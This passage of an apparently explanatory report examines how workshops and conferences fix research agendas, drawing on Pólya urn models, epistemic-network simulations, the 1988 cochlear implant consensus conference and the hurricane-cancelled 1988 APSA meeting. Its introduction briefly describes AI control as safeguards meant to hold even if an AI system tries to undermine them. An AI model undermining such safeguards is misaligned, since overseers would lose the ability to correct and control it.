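# How Workshops and Conferences Shape New Research Fields: Machine Learning Fairness, Adversarial Robustness and AI Control

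## What research venues are and what it would mean for one to fix an agenda

A research venue is a recurring workshop or conference where a research community presents, selects or discusses its work. New fields in computer science often get one within a few years of their first papers, while their members still disagree about what they are studying. The organizers of that first venue write down which topics belong and choose the reviewers and speakers. Those decisions might fix how the field defines its problem, how it measures progress and whose opinions are influential, or they might do little more than record what its members had already agreed on.

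This report draws on three fields. Research on adversarial robustness covers adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong, and ways of building models that withstand them. Machine learning fairness concerns how a model's decisions and errors affect different social groups. Between 2014 and 2018, it went from a one-day workshop to its own conference, now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). AI control, the youngest of the three, dates from 2023 and concerns safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is trying to undermine them.

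### Workshops, conferences and proceedings

In most sciences, researchers use conferences to discuss work that a journal will publish later. In computer science, peer-reviewed conferences are the primary publication venue, "on par with or preferred to journals", according to *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), a statement of best practice from the Computing Research Association. Conferences publish their accepted papers in a volume called the proceedings, and most of those papers never get a longer journal version. Hiring committees therefore treat proceedings papers as primary publications. Joseph Halpern and David Parkes, in *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (Communications of the ACM), describe publication in selective, leading conferences as the field's usual measure of research quality.

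A conference both brings people together and grades them. In a 2009 opinion piece for Communications of the ACM, the theorist Lance Fortnow complained that rating papers and researchers had in practice become the main reason to hold one, ahead of spreading results, networking and recruiting, and arguing about controversial issues. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the strain that growth puts on AI conferences, give a more favorable list of purposes that includes peer-reviewed exchange, dissemination, community building and inclusion. Their list still involves some grading, because dissemination includes recognizing "thought leaders" through talks and awards.

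NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) is the largest AI conference. Its attendance rose from 1,354 in 2010 to roughly 26,000 in 2025, when it accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted, about one in four (NeurIPS, 2025).

A workshop is much smaller, often a single day attached to a larger conference, with light review and usually no formal publication. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) sets the length at seven to nine hours and makes all workshop papers non-archival, meaning they stay out of the proceedings. This suits unfinished ideas. A workshop may still help fix an agenda, even though its papers do little for a career, because a young field may have no other occasion on which most of its members meet. A place on the programme then counts for more than the formal rules suggest.

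A workshop also needs the approval of its host conference, which therefore partly decides which new fields get workshops. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, and its chairs considered the balance among research areas as well as the reviewers' opinions.

### What organisers control

The people who run a venue have a handful of instruments:

- The call for papers, the public text in which they say which topics and kinds of work they want. At NeurIPS each workshop typically writes its own.
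- The programme committee, the researchers who decide which submissions to accept. Workshop proposals at NeurIPS have to list its members.
- The invited speakers, who get the longest slots without going through review.
- Prizes. NeurIPS honoured seven papers in 2025, out of more than five thousand.
- Competitions, in which organisers supply the task, the data and the scoring rule. NeurIPS (2026), in its reviewing guidelines for competitions, asks reviewers to judge proposals "as infrastructure for advancing the field", and NeurIPS (2026), announcing this year's competitions, credits many past ones with producing widely used benchmark datasets.
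- Invitations to attend, where a meeting is not open to all comers.

Each of these six instruments has limits. Zamzmi and colleagues bar workshop organisers from giving talks at their own workshop, and bar both organisers and their students from submitting papers to it. They cap the team at eight people and ask the organisers of a recurring workshop to add people who have not run it before. These rules apply to workshops at one large conference. A group that holds its own meeting sets its own rules, so the same instruments can be much stronger at one venue than at another.

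### Agendas, consolidation and lock-in

"Agenda" covers three things that can change separately.

One part of a research agenda is the problem framing, a field's working statement of what its problem is and what would count as solving it. In fairness research, a better algorithm might equalise a lending model's error rates across groups, but no algorithm can settle whether a bank should use such a model at all. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months observing a corporate data science team and concluded that whether people consider a project fair often depends as much on how the team formulated the problem as on the resulting model. They also tried to explain why particular formulations prevail over alternatives that seem ethically preferable. The study covered only one team, but it shows that a framing can prevail through everyday working practice,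 without the involvement of a programme committee.

A benchmark is a shared dataset or test, with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare methods. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community adopts them as its common basis for comparison. A venue could therefore matter a good deal to whether a newly released dataset becomes a benchmark. A benchmark also frames the problem, because its dataset specifies the task. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that legions of researchers had chased the best classifier for irises or mushrooms, two standard test datasets, with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

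A field's status hierarchy is the ranking of people and institutions by which it decides whose work to notice, invite and fund. Benchmarks help determine this ranking. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that top scores bring prestige, citations and institutional influence, and that these rewards increasingly go to industry-funded labs as competitive systems become more expensive to build. Their argument is philosophical and draws on other people's studies and some well-known incidents, so it is better at describing a plausible mechanism than at measuring one.

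Lock-in is the persistence of an early choice because switching is difficult, even after the reasons for the choice have weakened. The idea comes from economics. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and showed that chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the most efficient. For example, according to the economic history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another. A researcher choosing a benchmark has a similar reason to keep the old one, because a new benchmark has no earlier scores to compare results with.

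Economists disagree about how much to read into such cases. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, apply a stricter standard. They do not count an outcome as a failure if people regret it but could not have foreseen it, or could not now change it without unreasonable sacrifice. For it to be a failure, a better option must have existed, people must have known of it, and switching must have been worthwhile. This standard is useful for judging whether anyone made a mistake, while the looser definition is useful for judging whether an early choice still shapes a field, regardless of who was to blame. But the requirement of a known alternative is worth keeping under either definition, because a field may stay on its course only because it has no alternative.

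Lock-in is easy to confuse with consolidation, in which people who work on related things find each other and come to share terms. A first workshop mostly serves consolidation. Zamzmi and colleagues write that good workshops have helped to "crystallize common problems", and groups that each use their own definitions cannot compare results or notice when two of them have found the same thing. In the first few years, lock-in and consolidation look the same from outside, since in both the vocabulary narrows and papers start to resemble each other. The difference appears only once the reasons for choosing an early definition or test weaken. Members of a field that has merely consolidated then drop it and keep talking to each other, while members of a locked-in field keep using it and acknowledge its weaknesses in the limitations sections of their papers.

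A venue has fixed an agenda only if something its organisers did settled a framing, a benchmark or a ranking that could have gone another way, and the result held after the reasons for it had weakened. A venue that launched a benchmark which everyone abandoned two years later had influence but did not fix the agenda. A field can also be locked in to a choice that no venue had any part in.

### Three hypotheses

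The argument that venues fix agendas starts from scarcity. Fortnow's history of computer science conferences describes how, in the 1980s, the major conferences could no longer accept most of the qualified papers, and their choices among borderline papers came to favour certain subareas. Researchers from the top departments dominated the programme committees and, "not necessarily consciously", helped set the agenda by favouring areas that suited their own faculty, students and graduates. The committees also decided by consensus, which favoured safe papers over new directions. This pressure should be greater in a young field with a single venue, because a rejected author has nowhere else to submit.

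This is an insider's recollection, and one of his own figures complicates it. Nearly half of the papers that won the Gödel Prize, the main award for papers in theoretical computer science, were at first rejected by the top theory conferences or never appeared there. Fortnow takes this as proof of bad selection, which it may well be. It also means that important work got past the gatekeepers and won recognition anyway. (The figure cannot count the papers whose authors gave up.)

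A rival view is that venues ratify choices already made in papers and datasets and by funders and companies. Raji and colleagues give an example from speech recognition and machine translation, where researchers came to compare algorithms on fixed tasks with shared data and an independent scorer. The practice spread widely with sponsorship from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and data from IBM. Timing also supports this view. Chen and colleagues put the life cycle of much AI research at under seven months, while the big conferences meet once a year, so work is now commonly out of date by the time its authors present it. Workshop selection is further evidence, because a proposal to NeurIPS has to show a clear and topical problem and name suitable speakers, and a group that can do this has probably already agreed on a good deal.

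Ratifying an existing idea can still affect a field. If the literature contains four candidate definitions and a call for papers names one, the organisers may have shifted the field towards it even though they did not invent it.

The third hypothesis is that research agendas get corrected at venues. A meeting puts critics in the same room as the people they criticise, and Zamzmi and colleagues note that good workshops have explicitly contrasted competing frameworks. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers on evaluations and datasets invites work on the failure modes of existing benchmarks and on saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. FAccT went further and published a critique of itself, *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which reported that the conference's papers had concentrated on machine learning and quantitative fairness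 at the expense of policy and governance. But a venue can easily make room for criticism, which counts as correction only if different papers follow. Branford and Kraft observe that growing awareness of the flaws in benchmarks does not seem to have made benchmarks less important.

More than one of these can hold in the same field. Organisers might ratify a benchmark that everybody already used and, by their choice of speakers, fix the status hierarchy for a decade. *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (Lampel and Meyer, 2008) allows for this. It describes field-configuring events, temporary gatherings that shape an emerging field's categories, standards and reputations, as both products and drivers of the field's evolution. It makes more sense to assess each choice separately than to judge a venue as a whole.

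### Four tests

Counting a venue's papers cannot show which hypothesis is correct. FAccT would have published many papers on fairness metrics whether it created the interest in them or the interest came from elsewhere. Laufer and colleagues remark that FAccT has played a leading role in shaping its field's research agenda, but they offer this as a reason for studying its papers. Four further questions help decide between the hypotheses.

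The test of order is whether the choice came after the venue. If a definition was already standard in papers before the first workshop met, the workshop did not originate it. Papers should be dated by their first public version, since proceedings can appear many months later. Order is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them, because a choice that came after a venue may have come from somewhere else. Researchers also sometimes write a paper because they know a workshop is coming, so a workshop can influence papers that appear before it.

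The test for lock-in is whether a choice persisted after critics had published their objections and a usable alternative existed, meaning one that people other than its inventors could obtain, afford and get to work. Branford and Kraft say that researchers keep using flawed benchmarks partly because nothing better exists yet, and where that is true, continued use is weak evidence of lock-in. Persistence also takes time to observe, so the test cannot be applied to a venue in its second year, however uniform its papers look.

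The test of channel is whether the choice can be traced to something organisers control. Competitions are the easiest to trace, because their organisers set the data and the scoring, and later papers have to name the dataset they used. Each year's call for papers can be compared with what authors then submitted. Committee discussions are mostly private, so reviewers' preferences usually have to be inferred from the results, which is weaker evidence. If no channel can be found, it is more likely that researchers were copying one another directly.

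The final test, comparison, is whether people outside the venue chose differently. These could be authors at other conferences, scholars in a neighbouring discipline or engineers at companies with the same practical problem. If they settled on the same framing without much contact with the venue, a common cause such as a popular dataset or a large funder explains the agreement better than the venue does. If they chose a different framing, the venue becomes a more likely cause of the insiders' choice. But contact is hard to rule out, because outsiders read the same papers and sometimes attend the same meetings. A venue with very wide influence could leave no unaffected group to compare it with, and would then appear to have had no influence.

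## Why early choices can persist: models of how researchers follow one another

Researchers decide what to work on partly by looking at what other researchers are doing. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have built simple models of this habit. The models can help work out how much copying it takes for an early choice to last, and when a lasting choice is likely to be a bad one. They can't show that a particular workshop fixed an agenda.

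### Copying in proportion: the Pólya urn

The simplest of these models is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each ball stands for a paper, and each colour for a framing of the field's problem. The first new author picks each framing with probability 1/2. If she picks white, two of the three papers are now white, so the next author picks white with probability 2/3.

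The white share varies widely at first and then settles, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. Where it settles is due to chance alone. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), the final share follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of white and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. In half of these runs, one framing gets more than three-quarters of the papers, although neither had any advantage.

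If the process starts with ten papers on each side, the final share follows a Beta(10,10) distribution, with a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.11. Fewer than two runs in a hundred end with a split of three to one or more.

This is why it matters how early a field meets. In the urn model, a framing's expected final share equals its current share. Suppose a first workshop brings in five extra papers on one framing. If the field had one paper on each side beforehand, that framing's expected final share rises from 50% to 86%. With ten on each side it rises to 60%, and with a hundred on each side to 51%. "Early" here refers to the number of papers already published, so a field that had published two hundred papers before its first workshop met late, even if only eighteen months had passed.

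The urn also shows why a publication record is poor evidence of influence. Any two equally long sequences of draws with the same number of white balls are equally likely, which probabilists call exchangeability. The papers from an urn therefore look exactly like the papers from a field with no copying, in which some outside cause, such as a funder's preference, set the odds before the first paper and every author then chose independently. No statistical test on the sequence of papers can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them takes outside information, such as what happens to a field when an accident cancels one of its meetings.

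A real workshop differs from the urn in several ways. Researchers submit by a common deadline, mostly without seeing one another's submissions, so they copy last year's shares and not each other. This reduces the role of chance. If the first twenty papers after the initial pair arrive all at once and later ones arrive singly, the standard deviation of the final share falls from 0.29 to 0.14. On the other hand, the urn counts every paper equally, while an invited talk reaches the whole room and a poster reaches only those who stop to read it, so a speaker's paper may be worth several balls. The urn also never loses old papers or gains a third colour, whereas researchers in young fields constantly forget papers and invent framings.

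### When a lead feeds on itself

Proportional copying is fairly mild, because the less popular framing keeps its share and continues to attract authors. Suppose instead that authors overweight popularity and choose each framing with probability proportional to the square of its paper count. A framing that leads by two papers to one then attracts the next author with probability 80%, up from 67% under proportional copying, and one that leads by three to one does so with probability 90%. If each framing starts with one paper, the framing chosen by the next author also gets every later paper in 54% of runs.

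*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) shows in general that if feedback is sufficiently stronger than proportional, one colour ends up with all but a finite number of the draws. The strength of the copying also determines whether the more attractive of two framings wins. When authors copy in proportion, the more attractive framing eventually takes nearly the whole field, however unlucky its start. Under the stronger feedback, the winner remains random, and in the squared example a framing half as attractive as its rival still takes every paper in about one run in ten.

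Brian Arthur's increasing returns, where an option becomes more useful as more people adopt it, lead to a similar result without imitation. Each adopter chooses whichever option is best for them at the time. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. One side gets ahead by chance, and the other drivers then choose it too.

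His formal model has equal numbers of two kinds of adopter, who arrive in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B. For example, this preference might be worth five points, and each earlier adopter might add one point to a technology's payoff. While the technologies are within five adopters of each other, everyone follows their own preference, so each new adopter is equally likely to choose A or B. Once A is six ahead, even people who prefer B do better by choosing A, and nobody chooses B again. With these numbers, one technology or the other locks in after 36 adopters on average.

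Lock-in can also happen without luck, as Arthur shows with adopters who all have the same taste. If A is better at first but B would improve faster with use, everyone takes A, and B never gets the use that would have improved it. Researchers could settle on an easy benchmark over a more realistic one in this way without anybody making a mistake. Arthur later found that rational expectations about other people's future choices can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

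This model describes real benefits as well as a risk. Twenty methods tested on one benchmark allow 190 pairwise comparisons, while the same twenty spread evenly over four benchmarks allow only 40. The leading benchmark is therefore more useful to each newcomer, and researchers who refused to settle on one would lose most of their ability to tell which methods work.

Two of Arthur's assumptions fit workshops badly. He assumes that adopters choose once and permanently, but researchers choose again with every paper and can report results on two benchmarks at once, so switching is easier than in his model. He also assumes that nobody promotes either technology, but a workshop that runs a competition on its own dataset promotes that dataset. In the example above, a competition with six entrants at the start would decide the outcome.

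### Sharing results

The authors in an urn learn nothing from their own work. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied scientists who do learn, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. His worked example has four medical researchers, an old treatment that everybody understands, and a new one that may be better or worse:

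1. The researchers start out giving the new treatment a probability of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better.
2. Each works on the treatment she thinks superior. Two of them therefore test the new one, while the other two learn nothing about it.
3. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to come out mildly against it. On Zollman's numbers the chance of this is 16%.
4. All four meet and share their results. Updating by Bayes's rule takes their probabilities down to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46.
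5. Everyone is now below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again, and no evidence can arrive to correct the error.

If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would have stood at 0.56 and run another round of tests.

Zollman then simulated small groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, everyone saw all the results. The fully connected groups agreed much faster, but more often on the worse option. A wheel, which is the circle plus one person whose results everybody sees, fell in between. Across all networks of six people, success depended on the density of connections and had no correlation with how unequally they were distributed.

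The example resembles a workshop, but it is weak evidence that young fields should avoid holding one. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) showed that the circle has a substantial advantage only when a small group is choosing between nearly equal options. Zollman's better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With ten researchers running a thousand trials each per round, the circle's advantage shrank to under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from the circle even at 50.1%. A fully connected group of 100 got the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while a circle of 100 always got it right but took 1,977.

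The effect holds when there are few researchers, little data and two options of nearly equal merit. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies, because withholding data makes little sense when data are already scarce. Researchers can keep testing an option that seems to be losing, out of stubbornness or a wish to explore, or the field can require more evidence before dropping one. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) accepts that diversity of approach matters only for difficult problems. It also cites laboratory experiments in which limiting what people saw sometimes improved a group's performance on search tasks, so the effect is not just an artefact of one simulation. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) uses a different simulation to show that unrestricted exchange can make even cooperative agents who process information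 perfectly less accurate.

A young field plausibly meets the model's conditions of few researchers and little data, but the model's account of evidence fits it poorly. Zollman's scientists observe success rates on a common scale, and a problem framing has no success rate. Two groups with different definitions of fairness can each publish good results for years without either learning that the other's definition was better. The model fits better when researchers choose between techniques under a benchmark they already share. A workshop also adds little to the density of the network, because it lasts only a day and preprints connect the same people for the rest of the year.

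Meetings may add social pressure. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) gave the agents in a similar model a preference for acting as their neighbours do, and found that this generally made it harder for the community to reach an accurate consensus. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that as scientists come to share problems, data, methods and collaborators, they grow more confident in one another's findings even though genuine replication becomes less likely.

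Talking can also correct one kind of error. Zollman describes a line of people who each privately draw three marbles from a bag and then announce only whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The first person announces red. The second has drawn two blue and one red, but she can infer that the first saw at least two reds. Blue can therefore at best tie across their six draws, so she announces red as well. Everyone behind her reasons in much the same way, and the whole line can end up wrong even though all the marbles together would have shown the right answer. Economists call this an information cascade, and it would never have started if people had shown their marbles. Researchers who know only which benchmark their colleagues use are in much the same position. A workshop could stop such a cascade if its programme gives those colleagues time to explain why they chose the benchmark.

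### Status

The models so far treat every researcher alike. The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) describes how eminent scientists get disproportionately large credit for their contributions, while little-known ones get disproportionately little for comparable work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (2016) treats the Matthew effect and Arthur's increasing returns as the same principle, that accumulated resources help to attract more. In an urn model of Merton's effect, the balls represent units of recognition.

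Merton's evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he points out that the laureates benefited from the effect they described, so resentment could not explain their accounts. He also reports a case that comes close to an experiment. The biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote two papers together, published them back to back in the same journal issue and alternated the order of their names. Lewontin was better known to the journal's readers, and the paper with his name first received about 525 citations, while the other received about 310. The gap suggests that reputation affected citations, but one paper described a method and the other its results, so the difference in content may explain part of it.

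Through the Matthew effect, an author's status can influence how a new field frames its problems. If readers notice an eminent author's paper more, its framing adds more than one ball to the urn. This can help the field. Merton thought that eminent scientists help to focus attention, and that their self-assurance leads them to look for risky but important problems and to highlight what they find. Researchers who don't know each other and are working on half-formed problems may need someone whose opinion they all take seriously.

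The organisers of a first workshop have to pick speakers before the field has much of a record, so they are likely to pick people who earned their reputations elsewhere. The workshop would then mostly reproduce an existing status hierarchy rather than create a new one. Merton adds that gaps in advantage widen only until "dampened by countervailing processes". The NeurIPS limits on workshop organisers are one such process, which an independent meeting may lack.

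### Dividing the work, and when not to

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a scientific community should divide its effort among rival approaches. He imagines chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of a molecule, one more promising than the other. Each chemist sensibly picks the more promising method, so nobody is pursuing the other one if it fails.

Kitcher supposes that a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's highest possible chance of success and *k* is how quickly the chance approaches *p* as people join. If *N* people are divided between two methods that cannot both succeed, the chance that one succeeds is highest when (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*) of them work on the first. For example, with twenty chemists, *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.2, the chance of success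 is 59% if everyone works on the first method and 79% if twelve work on the first and eight on the second.

If the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will leave the crowded method for better odds on the other without being told to. In this example, they settle with fifteen on the crowded method and five on the other, which gives a 76% chance of success. Kitcher concludes that ambition can serve a community better than high-minded individual judgement.

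This depends on everyone recognising a correct answer, whichever method produced it. Chemists can do that for a molecule, but a field that disagrees about how to frame its problem often cannot, so the people who run its venue have to decide what deserves a prize. If they honour only work within the dominant framing, they remove the incentive that should have sent five chemists to the other method.

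The incentive for researchers to divide themselves among methods can fail even when the prize is fair. If a method's prospects improve very slowly until a critical mass of people has adopted it, one person gains nothing by switching to it, and the whole community can stay on a single method even though a split would be better. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move an entire group at once. A new workshop could do the same for people in many laboratories, which would increase the diversity of methods.

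A small field also has reason to agree when its methods need a critical mass of researchers. If two methods each need at least as many people as the field contains, Kitcher's model assigns everyone to the more promising one, because a split would leave both groups too small to make progress. Two dozen researchers split across four framings might make no progress on any of them. Early agreement can be harmless even when nobody has examined the alternatives properly. In Zollman's model, if the established option is better, every network settles on it, and well-connected networks do so faster.

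A field could in principle agree on one approach while it is small and split once it has enough people to support a second. By then, newcomers have many papers on the first approach to copy. If the second approach accounts for ten of a field's first 200 papers, its share would reach one third only after 85 more papers, and only if all of them adopted it.

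## What studies of other fields show about the power of conferences

Publication records alone cannot distinguish copying from a common outside cause, so evidence about the effects of meetings has to come from elsewhere. Organisation scholars have written histories of particular meetings, a few of which seem to have settled the future of an industry. These histories cover the right outcome, a change in what a field accepts as its standard, but they rarely have anything to compare it with. Economists get good comparisons from chance events that kept researchers away from a meeting or talk they would otherwise have attended, but they mostly count co-authors and citations.

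### Field-configuring events

The field-configuring events that Lampel and Meyer describe, gatherings that shape a field, include trade shows, technology contests and business ceremonies as well as professional meetings. To make the term usable in research, they list six characteristics. Such an event:

1. brings together in one place people from different professions, organisations and regions;
2. lasts from a few hours to a few days;
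3. leaves unstructured time for people to talk face to face;
4. includes some ceremony or drama;
5. gives people an occasion to exchange information and make sense of it together;
6. produces contacts and reputations that people can use elsewhere.

Almost any academic workshop with a coffee break and a best paper award meets all six criteria. None of them requires the field to be different afterwards, so an event can meet them all without having configured its field.

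Lampel and Meyer describe what makes an event more likely to influence its field. An event has a strong "field mandate" if the main players give it formal authority, or if it comes close to a monopoly on legitimacy. One of their examples is the DARPA Grand Challenge, the US government's contest for self-driving vehicles. An event with a weak mandate works mainly as a place to meet people, and any influence comes through the projects that small groups of attendees start there. Events in an emerging field tend to set standards, define practices and codify vocabulary, while those in a mature field mostly reinforce what members already believe. A young field's only workshop could therefore have a strong mandate without formal authority, because it has no competitor.

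An event can impose a measure of progress by holding a contest. Lampel and Meyer cite work on early bicycle races, where inventors could display and promote their designs. The races measured only speed, but winning earned a designer a reputation that was useful well beyond racing. Benchmark competitions in computer science work in much the same way.

These ideas come mostly from studies of influential events. Lampel and Meyer recount that the research programme began in conversations among colleagues who had studied such meetings and concluded that they often led to turning points. These colleagues then recruited others who thought alike. Cases chosen this way will include many influential events, so they cannot show how often a typical meeting changes anything. Lampel and Meyer also warn that organisers often fail to get the outcome they wanted, and that events sometimes redirect a field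 without being intended to.

### Cochlear implants, 1985 to 1988

One of the clearest cases is Raghu Garud's 2008 study of cochlear implants, published in the same journal issue as Lampel and Meyer's essay. A cochlear implant helps some deaf people hear by electrically stimulating the auditory nerve from inside the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. In the 1980s, developers disagreed about how many signals the device should send. A single-channel implant sent one, which conveyed rhythm and loudness and helped people lip-read and notice a car horn or a doorbell. A multi-channel implant divided sound into frequency bands and stimulated a different place in the cochlea for each, as the healthy ear does. This offered more hope of understanding speech by ear alone, but required a more complicated device with a longer electrode.

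The American company 3M sold a single-channel cochlear implant, and the Australian company Nucleus sold a multi-channel one. Supporters of the two designs also disagreed about what an implant was for. Those who favoured one channel emphasised safety, since a short electrode disturbed less of the inner ear. Those who favoured several channels wanted to judge success by how much speech a patient understood.

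At meetings in 1985 and 1987, the rival camps presented results from different devices on different tests. Each could report progress on its own test, but listeners could not tell whether a good score on one was better than a good score on the other. The meetings settled nothing, which shows that a field's members can meet without agreeing on a measure. Each camp had invested money and reputation in its device and had no reason to adopt a test on which it expected to lose.

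The 1988 meeting, held by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had different rules. It was a consensus conference, in which a panel hears evidence from specialists in public and then writes a joint statement for doctors. The 14-member panel cut a draft sentence to the effect that no type of implant could be called superior, and its final statement favoured multi-channel devices. 3M later closed its implant programme.

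The deleted sentence is the best evidence that the conference mattered. It shows that the panel could have issued a neutral statement until late in the process, and it ties the outcome to wording the panel controlled. The evidence that the statement caused 3M's withdrawal is weaker. Both devices were on the US market by the end of 1985, so surgeons and patients had more than two years to form a preference before the statement. A company that was losing customers might have left the business anyway, and the panel may only have hastened its exit.

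Later evidence supported the panel's early consensus. In 1993 Cohen, Waltzman and Fisher published a randomised trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which patients with multi-channel implants recognised speech better than patients with a single-channel one. Multi-channel designs have been standard ever since, but this was not lock-in, because the reasons for choosing them grew stronger after the conference.

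The trial could show that the device was the right choice only because people had by then accepted speech recognition as the thing to measure. No trial could have shown that understanding speech mattered more than protecting the inner ear. That was the field's judgement about what patients needed. It was probably right, but researchers who inherit such a standard can easily forget that it was a choice.

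The NIH conference was also very different from an academic workshop. It had a single question with two main answers, a panel whose task was to choose between them, and the authority of a government agency. Research workshops usually have none of these and are more often like the meetings of 1985 and 1987.

### Climate summits

The annual United Nations climate conferences meet Lampel and Meyer's criteria at least as well as any scientific meeting, and they have far more formal authority. In *On Melting Summits*, Schüßler and colleagues followed a series of them to find out why they had not led to meaningful solutions to global warming. They blamed much of this on growth. As the field became more complex and issues multiplied, each conference became less likely to produce change.

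Schüßler and colleagues also say that the climate conferences turned from a catalyst of change into a site of "field maintenance". Many kinds of participants found it useful to attend for their own purposes, but their activities there became disconnected from the institutions at the centre of climate policy. A conference in this state can keep growing while its influence declines.

The study appeared in 2014, so it covers only meetings held before the 2015 conference at which governments adopted the Paris Agreement. It also judges the summits by a very high standard, whether they cut emissions. A series of meetings can fail to solve a problem and still set the terms in which everyone discusses it, so the summits may still have influenced climate policy's categories and priorities. The case does rule out a simple link between a meeting's size or prominence and its power to change a field.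 The implant panel had 14 members and one question, while the summits had thousands of participants and a growing list of issues.

### The meeting that a hurricane cancelled

Histories like these cannot show what would have happened without the meeting. Hurricane Isaac came close to providing that comparison in 2012, when it led the American Political Science Association (APSA) to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August. The programme was already public, so economists know who would have attended and which papers they would have presented.

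Campos, Leon and McQuillin's *Lost in the Storm* used the cancellation to measure whether conferences lead people to work together. It compared APSA's meetings from 2009 to 2012 with those of the Midwest Political Science Association, which have a similar format and take place in April, months before the storm. Anything that made all political scientists less collaborative in 2012 should have affected both groups, so the paper estimates the effect of the cancellation as the difference between the two groups' changes in collaboration. The data cover 17,467 academics and about 86 million pairs of people named in the same programme.

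Across the eight meetings, 15.6% of participants later wrote a paper with another participant, not counting the co-authors of the paper they had come to present. The cancellation reduced this rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16% of the rate with a conference. An earlier summary by Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2017) gave a figure close to 18%, which is the same 2.4 points as a share of the lower rate without a conference.

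The lost partnerships were mainly between people at different institutions. In the full sample, a conference also roughly doubled the chance of writing with someone whose paper was in the same broad theme. This estimate halved and lost statistical significance when Campos and colleagues included only people who were almost certain to have attended. They found no effect on partnerships between people in the same session.

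Political scientists who missed the meeting did not publish detectably fewer papers. They found about as many new co-authors as they would have otherwise, but more often among people already close to their existing collaborators. The meeting therefore seems to have changed who worked together, but not how much they produced. This matters for a young field, whose members are often scattered across institutions, because co-authors have to agree on definitions and methods, at least for that paper. A meeting that connects separate groups could spread one group's framing to the others, or it could just as easily expose each group to alternatives. The co-authorship data do not show which happened.

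De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same storm to study the papers themselves. They assembled 29,142 papers from the two conference series and collected citation counts for about half of them. Presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited at least once within four years by between five and six percentage points. Of the papers from the cancelled meeting, 14.5% were cited in that time, so the relative increase was about 39%.

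The estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a gain of about eleven points. When de Leon and McQuillin compared only papers with closely matched authors, the four-year effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. They also found no clear four-year effect on a paper's chance of receiving five or more citations. The cancellation seems to have kept some papers from being noticed at all, but there is little sign that it changed which papers became influential.

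### Talks that people could not attend

A hurricane that cancels a conference cancels the talks along with the dinners and corridor conversations, so it can't show the effect of the talks alone. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, isolated that effect by using scheduling conflicts, since two talks that someone wants to hear at a large conference often take place at the same time. Their data came from Confer, a scheduling application used at 25 computer science conferences, where attendees marked the papers that interested them. The main sample has 2,481 users, 5,996 papers and 83,726 of these marks.

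Teplitskiy and colleagues measured an attendee's opportunity to hear a paper by how many papers she had marked in the same time slot. With only one, she was free to hear it. With two, she could hear at most one, so they counted half an opportunity for each, and with three, a third. They then asked whether people with more opportunity to hear a paper were more likely to cite it later. Their model adjusts for how often each paper is cited and how often each person cites others, so it compares, say, two people who wanted to hear the same talk when only one of them had a clash.

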